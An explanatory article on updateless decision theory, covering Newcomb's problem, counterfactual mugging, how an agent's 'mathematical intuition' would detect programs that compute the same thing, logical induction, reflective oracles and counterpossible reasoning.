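# Logical correlation and the recognition of identical programs in updateless decision theory

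## What is updateless decision theory, and what does it ask of mathematical intuition?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice for agents that are, or can usefully be described as, computer programs. Wei Dai published the first version in August 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the web forum LessWrong. The name came later, as Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* records. An agent that follows the theory evaluates a possible choice by working out how certain other programs would run if its own program returned that choice. It also never revises the probabilities of possible worlds in response to what it observes. Together, these features give attractive answers to several puzzles that older theories handle badly. They also make the theory depend heavily on a component that Dai called "mathematical intuition" and left unspecified. Among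 other things, this component must detect when another program computes the same thing as the agent's own.

The theory has never been settled. By 2023, in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai was no longer sure that it was "even on the right track".

### Expected utility and two puzzles

Most decision theories tell an agent to pick the option with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome, and an option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. These must be the probabilities of the outcomes *if* the agent takes the option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who doesn't study, reasoning that studying is wasted effort whether they will pass or fail. The student ignores the fact that studying changes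 the chance of passing. Decision theorists disagree about how to interpret the "if". Causal decision theory counts only what the option would bring about. Evidential decision theory uses ordinary conditional probability, so an option also gets credit for good states of the world that it indicates but doesn't cause.

Robert Nozick publicized the disagreement in 1969 with a problem that the physicist William Newcomb had devised. In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both.

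| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because doing so is $1,000 better in either column and the choice cannot alter what is already in the box. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever way the agent chooses. Using conditional probabilities, the expected value of taking one box is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and the expected value of taking both is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking one box, and would do so for any accuracy above 50.05%. The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality.

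The one-shot prisoner's dilemma raises the same issue with a second agent in place of the predictor. Two players who cannot communicate each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects gets 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. Yet two defectors get only 1 each, while two cooperators get 3 each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that any payoffs create the same dilemma if a lone defector does best, followed by mutual cooperators, then mutual defectors, then a lone cooperator.

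Suppose the players are psychological twins, who think alike and know it. Each twin's cooperation is then good evidence of the other's, but doesn't cause it. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating, causal decision theory recommends defecting, and each twin in effect faces a Newcomb problem. If the twins are two copies of one deterministic program with the same input, they cannot choose differently, so the outcomes with payoffs of 0 and 5 are impossible. The choice then looks like one between 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. UDT is largely an attempt to make this reasoning precise.

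### Dai's design

Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has its own source code S, the agent program, and an input string X that encodes all its memories and sensory data. It must return an output Y, which is its decision. "Run S" doesn't explain how to choose Y, because the question is what S should be.

Suppose that S returns Y on input X instead of some other string Z. Every program that calls S as a subroutine with input X then gets Y back, and its later steps may differ as a result. Dai called these effects the computational consequences of the choice. Someone who had the calling program could trace them line by line.

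The effects extend to programs that never call S. Suppose a program instead calls S′, a different subroutine that returns the same output as S for every input. If S returns Y on X, then so does S′, and the rest of the program's run follows from that output. Dai calls these effects logical consequences. They can also arise from looser relations, such as when S′ returns only the first bit of S's output or matches S on some of its inputs.

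The wider class matters in the case of the twins. Suppose one twin runs S and another runs S′, which has different code but gives the same output for every input. An agent that considered only computational consequences would cooperate with the first and defect against the second, even though no test of their behaviour could tell them apart.

Dai connects abstract computations to the physical world by treating the universe as a program too. A world program P represents a possible world and may run S as a part. The execution history E is the full record of how P runs, and the agent's preferences about the world become preferences about such records. Dai acknowledges that translating anyone's actual preferences into this form is an open problem, and the design assumes it has been solved.

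Tyrrell McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the design out as a specification. It now goes by the name UDT1, to distinguish it from a 2010 revision, UDT1.1, which picks a whole input-output mapping at once. To specify a UDT1 agent one has to supply:

- a sequence of world programs P₁, P₂, …;
- a set of inputs that the agent might receive and a set of outputs that it might return;
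- for each world program Pᵢ, the execution histories that it might produce, so far as the agent or its designers can tell;
- a utility function U, which gives a number to each combined history E = (E₁, E₂, …), with one entry per world program;
- a mathematical intuition M.

M takes an input X, an output Y and a combined history E. It returns M(X, Y, E), the probability that each world program Pᵢ would have the history Eᵢ if the agent program were to return Y on receiving X. For any fixed X and Y, these probabilities sum to 1 over all the combined histories. When the agent receives X, it computes for every possible output Y

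EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

and returns the output for which this sum is largest. Dai described the search as brute force only for simplicity, and called the use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty a temporary placeholder.

A commenter on Dai's post asked how the choice of output Y could affect the sum, since the utilities given by U depend only on histories. It does so only through M, which may assign a history one probability on the supposition that the output is Y and another on the supposition that it is Z. M therefore contains everything the agent believes about the effects of its choice, including the trivial belief that a program which calls S will get back whatever S returns. McAllister notes that M need not have access to the source code of the world programs, though Dai generally seems to assume that it does. The formula uses only the probabilities that M assigns.

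It also matters where the probabilities of the worlds themselves sit. An agent that is unsure which program its universe corresponds to needs weights for the candidates, and Dai put those weights in U. If the agent's preferences about one world do not depend on what happens in another, U is a weighted sum:

U(E) = w₁u₁(E₁) + w₂u₂(E₂) + …

Here wᵢ serves as a prior probability for world i, and uᵢ is the utility of how that world alone runs. M handles a different kind of uncertainty, called logical uncertainty, about what programs do even though their code already determines it.

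### Why the agent does not update

A textbook agent conditions on its evidence before it chooses. It removes the worlds that the evidence excludes, rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1, and maximises expected utility with the result. UDT1 does not condition on evidence, because the weights wᵢ are part of U, and U does not take X as an argument. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (AlephNeil, 2010) reduces the theory to a single instruction to maximise *unconditional* expected utility. LessWrong's entry on the theory describes the first version as one that "simply drops the observations".

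The agent still uses its evidence, even though it doesn't update the weights of the world programs. X identifies the call to S that the agent is answering, and so the places where its output can make a difference. If a world program never calls S with X, and its run doesn't depend on the answer in any other way, then it adds the same amount to the sum for every Y. It therefore doesn't affect the comparison, even if its weight isn't set to zero. Rescaling the remaining weights would multiply every option's score by the same factor, which wouldn't change which option is best.

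Dai worked through an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it earns the logarithm of the probability that it gave to the colour that comes up. The agent cares about the average score over all the orders in which the balls might come out. Say that the first ball was red, so that the input is a history with one red ball in it. Half of all the orders begin with a white ball. In those orders the world program never calls S with this input, so they cancel. In the other half, four of the nine remaining balls are red, and a stated probability y contributes

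½ · [4/9 · log y + 5/9 · log(1 − y)]

This is largest at y = 4/9, the same value that Bayesian updating gives. Updating would remove the factor of ½ at the front, but that factor does not affect which y is best.

So the agent acts like an ordinary updater unless a world that its evidence excludes depends on its answer.

UDT1 has consequences that are hard to accept even in cases with no predictor. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose then unpublished timeless decision theory had prompted Dai's post, replied in the comments that one might be forced to accept Dai's algorithm, and that this was "a huge bullet to bite". In Yudkowsky's example, a coin is tossed. If it lands tails, one person wakes in a red room; if it lands heads, one copy wakes in a red room and a googolplex of copies wake in green ones. Someone who wakes in a red room and reasons as if drawn at random from the copies will be all but certain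 of tails. A UDT1 agent in the red room bets as if tails had a probability of one half, since each world program calls S with the input "red room" exactly once and keeps its original weight. Yudkowsky admitted to not knowing how to interpret this behaviour as a set of beliefs. Perhaps one shouldn't try, because the formula outputs choices and never computes the probability of tails given what the agent sees.

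### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example of an excluded world that still matters comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Dai also credited Nesov with the no-update solution. Omega, an honest being that can predict choices, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands one way, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands the other way, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 when asked. The agent learns all this only after the toss, when it also learns that the coin landed on the side where Omega asks for the $100. The game will not be repeated, and the agent had no chance to sign a contract beforehand. Should the agent pay?

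An agent that updates will say no. The world with the $10,000 in it is out of the running, and paying just loses $100. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential decision theory both refuse. From a standpoint before the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. LessWrong calls the mismatch dynamic inconsistency, since followers of either theory would see the value of binding themselves in advance to an act that they later reject. (For causal decision theory this holds only if the offer to commit comes before Omega makes the copy or scan on which it bases its prediction.)

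Dai turned the story into a short world program and made heads the unlucky side, which was tails in Nesov's version. The agent starts with $100. When the coin is heads, the program calls S with the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S returns "give". When the coin is tails, it runs a prediction routine on S and the input "heads", and adds $10,000 if that routine returns "give". The agent's utility is the average of its final balances after heads and after tails.

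| | S gives | S refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | $0 | $100 |
| Tails, routine returns "give" | $10,100 | $10,100 |
| Tails, routine returns "refuse" | $100 | $100 |

The agent receives the input "heads". The heads row is easy, because the program calls S directly and the consequence is computational. In the tails rows the balance depends on the routine and not on any payment by S. Let r be the probability, according to M, that the routine returns "give" if S gives, and let s be the probability that it returns "give" if S refuses. Then

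giving is worth ½ · 0 + ½ · (100 + 10,000r) = 50 + 5,000r,

refusing is worth ½ · 100 + ½ · (100 + 10,000s) = 100 + 5,000s.

Giving has the higher expected value when 5,000(r − s) exceeds 50, that is, when r − s exceeds 0.01. If the agent had updated on "heads", the tails world would have had zero weight, r and s would have dropped out of the sums, and refusing would have been worth $100 and giving nothing.

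| r | s | Giving | Refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $5,050 | $100 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | $4,550 | $600 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | $2,600 | $2,550 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $2,550 | $2,600 |
| 1 | 1 | $5,050 | $5,100 |

With a perfect predictor the gap is $4,950, which is Nesov's figure. Giving still wins with a very poor predictor, as long as its prediction depends a little on what S returns. A predictor's track record alone doesn't determine whether the agent should give. The routine in the last row returns "give" about everybody, so it would have a flawless record among agents who all give, but the agent should keep its $100 because r and s are equal.

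*another attempt to explain udt* (2010) defends paying by assuming that the decision logically affects both the heads world and the tails world. The argument depends mostly on this assumption, which amounts to setting r = 1 and s = 0. An agent given only the program would have to get those numbers from M.

The same analysis applies to the older disputes. In Newcomb's problem, let r be the probability that the predictor expected one box given that S takes one box, and let s be that probability given that S takes both. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000r and taking both is worth 1,000,000s + 1,000, so taking one box is better when r − s exceeds 0.001. A causal decision theorist in effect insists that r = s, because nothing the agent does now can affect the prediction. For the twins with identical code, the other twin cooperates with probability 1 if S cooperates and 0 if S defects, so cooperating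 is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1.

One objection to paying concerns which possible worlds the agent considers. Commenters on Nesov's post imagined "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to exactly those agents who would have refused Omega. If the agent's prior chance of meeting No-mega is p and its chance of meeting Omega is 1 − p, then with Nesov's payoffs paying is worth 4,950(1 − p) and refusing is worth 10,000p. Paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. The usual answer is that one can just as easily imagine a being that rewards those who pay, and that these imagined beings cancel each other out. That may well be right, but it is a claim about the weights in U, which the theory does not supply. Whether UDT1 recommends paying therefore depends on what the other possible worlds are like.

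### What M has to get right

According to Dai, the agent must look inside the prediction routine and try to work out how accurate it is. This is trivial if the routine simply runs S on "heads" and passes on the result, because r = 1 and s = 0 can be read straight off the code. If the routine instead runs S′, a program that someone else wrote in a different style but that happens to return the same outputs, the correct values are still 1 and 0, but M can't read them directly off the code. If M misses the connection and sets r equal to s, the agent refuses to pay and can expect $100 when it could have expected $5,050. The opposite mistake, treating a routine as dependent on S when it isn't, costs $50 on average. The first mistake is far more expensive here because Omega's reward is so large, but other problems could reverse this.

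M must also leave some correlations out. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion inclines people to smoke and gives them cancer, while smoking itself is pleasant and harmless. Smokers get more cancer, so a naive use of conditional probability counts against smoking. AlephNeil argues that UDT recommends smoking. The decision-maker is choosing what S will be, and if a lesion had already shaped that choice, part of S would have been written beforehand. On this view, the decision-maker should ignore the supposed correlation. A commenter who otherwise liked the account replied that reframing the problem to get the right answer "seems like cheating". The complaint has some force, because the formula contains no rule for distinguishing a statistic that reflects S's output from one that merely accompanies it, and whoever builds M has to supply that rule.

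Another commenter on Dai's post proposed writing the world program so that the agent does not need M. The predictor would appear as a labelled call to an "oracle" that always returns the agent's future output. The agent would substitute each option for the labelled call in turn, simulate the world, and pick the option with the best result. This agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The reply was that a person who formalises the problem this way may already have solved most of it. An AI that met Omega in real life would have to decide for itself which parts of the world to label.

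The difficulty extends beyond predictors. Dai suggested as a default that the agent should care about all mathematical structures, following the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. M would then have to determine what depends on S in any branch of mathematics. A further comment on the post pointed out that even with a modest list of worlds, determining which of them contain the agent is far from trivial. A world program may depend on S without ever running it, because somebody in that world has reasoned about what S would return and acted on the answer.

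## Can an agent assign probabilities to how a program will run?

Suppose a world program computes the 10^100th decimal digit of pi and pays the agent if the digit is a 7. The code fixes the outcome, but no computer can finish the calculation in a reasonable time. M must still assign a probability to the execution history in which the agent gets paid. One in ten seems about right. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, points out that people give this answer readily, even though nobody has proved that the ten digits are equally common in pi.

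*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes logical uncertainty from the ordinary kind with the example of a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows the computer's algorithm may be unsure of the output because an unseen coin toss determined the input, and no amount of thinking will tell them how the coin landed. If they also know the input, they may still be unsure because they haven't worked out what the algorithm does with it. This uncertainty is logical, and thinking longer can resolve it without any new observation.

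### Why ordinary probability theory leaves no room

Probability theory requires that Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) whenever A implies B. Let φ be the claim that the 10^100th digit of pi is a 7. If φ is true, it follows from arithmetic alone, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, and Pr(φ) must be at least Pr(1 + 1 = 2), which is 1. If φ is false, its negation follows from arithmetic in the same way, so Pr(φ) must be 0. In either case, the theory rules out assigning φ a probability of 0.1. The same goes for P versus NP, the open question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. If a proof exists that they can't, a perfect probabilistic reasoner is already certain that they can't.

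Updating on a theorem doesn't help, because the theorem already had probability 1 and conditioning on it leaves every other probability unchanged. Yuan gives a more general explanation, using a result he attributes to the logician Haim Gaifman. Coherent probabilities that respect the axioms of arithmetic amount to a probability measure over the structures that satisfy those axioms. A theorem holds in every such structure, so a coherent reasoner can be unsure only about statements that the axioms leave undecided.

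One could relax the rule to require Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) only after someone has proved that A implies B. The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed something like this in 1967. But the relaxed rule doesn't specify what the probabilities should be before the proof is found, which is when M needs them.

M can't compute the ideal probabilities either. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) show in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that no formula of arithmetic can define an assignment that gives every truth of arithmetic probability 1. If one could, "has probability 1" would define truth for arithmetical sentences, and Alfred Tarski proved that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. If only the provable sentences are required to have probability 1, some assignments are definable, but none are computable.

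M needs less than this. Anyone can find out whether S returns "give" within a million steps by running S for a million steps. The obstacle for claims of this sort is the amount of computation needed to run the programs, and M has to assign probabilities before the agent has done that computation.

### Beliefs as prices

Logical induction produces such numbers. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* calls it the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty. Logical induction treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, so a price of 10 cents expresses a probability of 10%. A slow deductive process publishes more theorems as the days pass. By day n, it might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The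 reasoner must post prices every day and trade at them.

The traders are programs that search for mistakes in the prices. On day n, a trader produces an order to buy or sell shares in finitely many sentences. The size of the order may depend on all prices up to and including that day's. The trader must compute its strategy in time polynomial in n, and the order must vary continuously with the prices.

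Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process publishes the theorem on day t. From then on every share is worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day. This trader exploits the market, because its gains grow without limit and it never has more than about t/2 dollars at risk.

Garrabrant and colleagues define exploitation in general using assignments of "true" and "false" to all sentences. On each day, they value the trader's holdings under every assignment that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a market that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

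This definition lets a trader profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose "φ or ψ" is a theorem but neither φ nor ψ is. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once the theorem is proved, at least one of the two sentences is true under every remaining assignment, so the shares are worth at least $10. If shares paid out only on proof, prices would predict only provability, as *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out. Under this definition, even an unprovable sentence can keep a price above zero, and its price and its negation's price still come to total $1.

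The main theorem states that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove it by building one. Their algorithm lists all polynomial-time traders, gives copies of each one various budgets, and scales down any trade that could push a copy's losses past its budget. It then combines the copies into one large trader, giving trader number k with a budget of b dollars the weight 2^(−k−b). This large trader exploits the market if any trader on the list does. Each day the algorithm finds and posts prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because the trader's orders vary continuously with prices. If a trader buys at one price and sells at another, there is a price in between at which it does neither. Oscar Cunningham, commenting on Yuan's post, identified this as an application of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.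 The large trader therefore never exploits the market, so no trader on the list does either.

### What the criterion guarantees

Many results follow from the single condition that no trader can exploit the prices. The price of each sentence converges, since otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, and the limiting price of every theorem is 1.

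This alone isn't much of an achievement, because a program that gave every sentence probability 0 until it found a proof would also end up with probability 1 for every theorem. Logical inductors do better because they can assign high probabilities to theorems before finding the proofs. For any sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, … that a program can write down in polynomial time, the price of φₙ on day n tends to 1, however long the proofs are. If the price kept falling below 0.9, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and make at least 10 cents, without ever risking more than $1.

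If a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, a logical inductor will come to expect this for each new input long before anyone could run the program on it, even if no general proof exists. When there is no efficient way to predict which sentences in a sequence are true, the inductor's probabilities settle at the fraction of them that are true. For example, its probability that a particular very distant digit of pi is a 7 approaches 10%.

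The most useful consequence for M is that a logical inductor can be nearly certain that two programs' outputs match while remaining very uncertain about what either output is. This is the kind of dependence that logical correlation refers to. Let φₙ be the claim that S returns "give" on input n, and let ψₙ be the same claim about S′, a program with different code. Suppose both programs always halt and always agree. For each n, arithmetic then proves that φₙ holds if and only if ψₙ does, because a proof can run both programs, even if arithmetic cannot prove that they agree on *every* input. The equivalences are easy to write down, so their prices tend to 1, and the prices of φₙ and ψₙ approach each other. If φₙ stayed at 30 cents and ψₙ at 50, a trader could buy φₙ, sell ψₙ and keep 20 cents whatever the programs returned.

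Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the inventors of logical induction, commented on Yuan's post that if two sequences of hard sentences merely tend to be true or false together, the inductor's probabilities for them still approach each other, except where it can do better by telling them apart. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, suggests using logical induction when a program faces an unfamiliar opponent. The program could assign a probability to "the opponent cooperates" and revise it while the search for a proof continues.

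If a program never halts but arithmetic can't prove this, the probability assigned to "it halts" stays above zero permanently. But the probability assigned on day n to "it halts within f(n) steps" tends to 0 for any computable function f, no matter how fast f grows. An agent with a deadline could therefore treat such a program as one that won't finish.

### No guarantee on any particular day

These results all concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues say that an inductor learns something "in a timely manner" if, for any margin of error, there is a day after which the error in the price of the nth sentence on day n stays within that margin. They give no bound on when that day comes, and they prove that no general bound is possible.

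No computable function f can take any theorem φ and margin ε and return a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε. If one existed, a program could decide whether an arbitrary sentence φ is a theorem by running two searches side by side. One search looks for a proof of φ. The other looks for a margin ε and a day after f(φ, ε) on which the price of φ is 1 − ε or less. If φ is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its price settles below 1, and only the second succeeds. But no program can decide in general whether a sentence is a theorem of arithmetic.

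The problem is even worse for an agent with a fixed computing budget. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor remains one if someone changes its prices on any finite number of days. So if an agent only has time to run a thousand days of the algorithm before it must act, the criterion places no constraint on the prices it has by then. The algorithm does produce definite prices on day 1,000, but they depend heavily on the order in which it lists the traders, and Garrabrant and colleagues leave that order open.

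In the counterfactual mugging, the agent's decision depends on whether M connects S with the prediction routine. A logical inductor might find the connection eventually, but it isn't guaranteed to do so before Omega asks. Its guarantees also apply to sequences of similar sentences, whereas the agent faces one question about one routine. Concentrating on that question would help, but the algorithm has no mechanism for doing so. The philosopher David Corfield raised the same limitation in a comment under Yuan's post, asking what gives a mathematician a reasoned degree of belief in a particular conjecture. Corfield thought logical induction was unlikely to provide an answer.

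Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge most of this and call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They do suggest that a program with limited resources could use a partly trained inductor to identify which other facts are likely to be relevant to its question. They also give no guarantee for probabilities conditional on a false sentence. M needs these probabilities for every output that the agent doesn't return.

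Logical induction shows that a computable M could in principle discover logical correlations without a general proof that two programs agree, but it doesn't provide an M that anyone could rely on for a given decision.

### Worlds that contain the predictor

Unlike a digit of pi, a world program can include the computation that is trying to predict it. In the counterfactual mugging, the world program runs S, and S runs M to decide what to return, so M has to predict a computation that includes M. It can't do this by simulation, because the simulated S would call M, which would simulate S again, and so on forever. Two agents who try to predict each other by simulation have the same problem.

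Levine describes a simple way to stop the regress. With a small probability ε, each program acts without simulating anything, so the chain of simulations ends after about 1/ε levels on average. However, this gives the agent only a sample of what the other program might do, while M is supposed to supply a probability.

Even without a regress, a program may look up a forecast of its own behaviour and do the opposite, which makes any definite forecast about it wrong. Logical inductors handle this by settling on an intermediate price. Consider a sentence that is true if and only if its own price on day n is below 80 cents. Traders buy when the price is below 80 cents, because the sentence is then true, and sell when it is 80 cents or more, because the sentence is then false. As n grows, the price on day n tends to 80 cents and gets so close that no trader can determine whether it is below 80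 cents.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, in *Reflective Oracles* (2015), dealt with the problem using randomness. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can toss coins and can also consult the oracle. One asks whether program T, on a given input, produces output A with a probability greater than p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the two are exactly equal, it may answer at random. (For programs that might never halt, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs.)

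*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) explains how this handles a program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Suppose T asks the oracle whether T outputs A with a probability above ½, then outputs B if the answer is yes and A if it is no. If q is the probability of a yes, T outputs A with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above ½, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, so 1 − q would be 0. If 1 − q were below ½, the oracle would have to answer no every time, so 1 − q would be 1. Only q = ½ is consistent, because the oracle may answer at random when the probability of A is exactly ½.

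Wyeth and colleagues use these oracles to solve an old problem in game theory. A player who learns about opponents by Bayesian updating needs a prior that gives their actual strategies positive probability, which game theorists call a grain of truth. This is hard to arrange when the opponents are also Bayesian players, because their strategies depend on their beliefs about everyone else. Earlier solutions covered only small classes of strategies. With a reflective oracle, a single class can include every computable strategy and the best strategies for players with any reasonable prior over that class.

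A suitable oracle is also limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of approximations that converge to the right probabilities. As with logical induction, these approximations come with no bound on their error, so an agent that stops at a fixed time cannot tell how close its probabilities are to the right ones.

This solves the problem of mutual prediction but does not give M the correlations it needs. Wyeth and colleagues assume that each player treats the other players' strategies as independent of its own. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, such a player defects against an exact copy of itself, because it holds the copy's choice fixed while comparing its own options.

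*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) removes that assumption. Its agents form beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, so they predict their own actions along with everything else. Their prior assigns higher probability to universes with shorter descriptions. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because much of one agent's description can be reused for the other. Before it has any evidence, such an agent therefore treats its own choices as evidence about what others will do, and it cooperates with an identical copy. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the prior always produces some dependence of this kind between the agent's policy and its environment.

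This is probably the closest thing so far to a principled source for the correlations in M, since nobody has to write them in by hand. But it relies on a version of reflective oracles to keep the agents' predictions consistent, and the predictions become reliable only as the agents gain experience. It is also a form of evidential decision theory, so an agent that learns its correlations this way still needs a way to ignore misleading ones, such as the link between smoking and cancer in the smoking lesion problem. Because these agents update on what they observe, they would presumably refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging.

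### What is an execution history?

So far, M's probabilities have been about things that are easy to specify, such as a digit or a "give", but UDT1's formula sums over complete execution histories. In a LessWrong discussion of the formula, Vladimir Nesov objected that it is unclear what kind of object a history is. A program is a finite text that determines everything the program will do. The record of its steps may be infinite, and an agent can work with that record only through a finite description. The program for the counterfactual mugging halts after a few lines, but a program that represents a whole universe may never halt. The infinite sequences of steps also can't all be put in a list, so the formula can't simply add them up one by one.

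Nesov suggested treating a program as a set of axioms about its own behaviour. A history is then another set of axioms that describes that behaviour in a different way, and it can include facts about what the program does with particular inputs. M would give the probability of a statement of the form "if the agent's program behaves like B, then the world program behaves like Y". Since B and Y are finite texts, a logical inductor can assign a probability to this statement.

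One problem with this suggestion is that two descriptions may fit the same run without the agent knowing it. Nesov noted that whether they are equivalent can depend on what one assumes about the agent. If the agent counts one run twice under different descriptions, its expected utilities will be wrong. M therefore needs a set of descriptions that exclude one another and cover every possibility, with probabilities that sum to 1. A logical inductor's prices come to satisfy such constraints over time, but they may violate them on any given day.

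### Probability as a degree of caring

Besides M's probabilities, UDT1 has the weights that U contains for each world program. Dai has suggested elsewhere that such probabilities represent how much one cares about each world. On this view, a weight of one half isn't an estimate of the chance that a certain world is the real one, or of anything else. This fits well with the agent's refusal to update, because seeing that the coin landed heads is no reason to care less about what happens in the world where it landed tails.

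The boundary between these weights and M is partly a matter of choice. Suppose an agent knows only part of a world program's code. Nesov pointed out that it could list every complete program that fits what it knows and give each one a weight, which moves the uncertainty out of M. (Nesov also insisted that Dai's weights belong to histories of worlds rather than to worlds, a distinction that matters once one writes the theory down formally.)

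Dai's suggestion may explain the weights in U, but M's probabilities for the digit of pi need a different account. There the agent knows the whole program, which has only one possible run. If the digit is a 3, no world program on the list has a run in which it is a 7, so it is hard to see what caring about that history would mean. An agent that assigns 90% to a 7 is also further from the truth than one that assigns it 10%, whereas two agents who care about different worlds can agree on every fact.

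That makes it less obvious that the agent should multiply M's probabilities by utilities and add up the results, a step Dai called a placeholder. One standard argument for it is that an agent who violates the rules of probability and expected utility will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. Garrabrant and colleagues note a difficulty that the philosopher Ellery Eells raised in 1990, which is that a bookmaker can offer such bets to anyone who doesn't know a logical fact that the bookmaker knows, so only a logically omniscient agent is safe. Logical induction weakens the requirement by considering only traders that work in polynomial time, but it gives a standard for prices and not a rule for making choices.

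The expected utility calculation also leaves out the option of thinking for longer. Suppose somebody offers the agent $10 for naming the 87,653rd digit of pi. If M gives each digit a probability of 10%, every answer has an expected value of $1, and the agent may as well pick one at random. But an ordinary computer can work out the digit almost at once and earn the full $10. Even if M computes the digit before reporting a probability, something has to decide how long M should work on each question, and UDT1 has no rule for that. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage asked for an extension of probability theory that accounts for the time and effort that thinking takes, and Garrabrant and colleagues list this among the problems that logical induction leaves open.

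## What follows from supposing an output the agent will not give?

To choose between two outputs, UDT1 needs M's probabilities for both, but S is a fixed program and returns only one of them. If S returns "give" on the input "heads", then "S returns 'refuse' on 'heads'" is logically impossible, like 2 + 2 = 5. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, call supposing something logically impossible a counterpossible. They knew of no formal method for evaluating counterpossibles that would suit a decision theory.

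The agent doesn't know which of its options are impossible until it has finished deciding, so M has to supply probabilities for all of them. The agent rejects an option partly because of the probabilities M supplies for it.

### Drescher's puzzle

The AI researcher Gary Drescher found a simple case in which this goes wrong. An agent must choose one of the actions A1, A2, …, An, and it knows that action Ai is worth i. While considering A6, it reasons: "Suppose I choose A6. I maximise utility, so I would choose A6 only if it were worth at least as much as A7. A6 must therefore be worth at least 7." The same reasoning makes every other action look as good as the best one.

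Dai replied that S is "simply not programmed to think that". The world program calls S, receives an action Ai and sets the utility to i. To evaluate A6, the agent runs this program with "return A6" in place of S and gets 6. It evaluates the other actions the same way and returns An. The procedure has no step for working out why S would have returned A6. Dai added that this assumes M works by substitution.

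Yudkowsky thought the reply needed more machinery, because the inference Drescher described is often a good one. Suppose you choose an action, briefly lose your memory, and then learn from a trustworthy source that you chose A6. You should conclude that you had calculated a higher expected utility for A6 than for A7. But an agent that is still deciding must avoid this conclusion. Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with the Kennedy assassination. If you learn that Lee Harvey Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, you conclude that somebody else did. But on the standard account, if Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, nobody would have.

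Causal graphs, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl formalised, capture the difference. Each node stands for a fact, and arrows run from causes to effects. To ask what would happen if the agent chose A6, one cuts the arrows into the node for its choice, sets that node to A6, and follows the arrows out of it. The values of the actions are upstream of the choice, so they do not change. Yudkowsky proposed splitting M into a part that invents the graph, which was "still magic", and a part that updates it by Pearl's rules.

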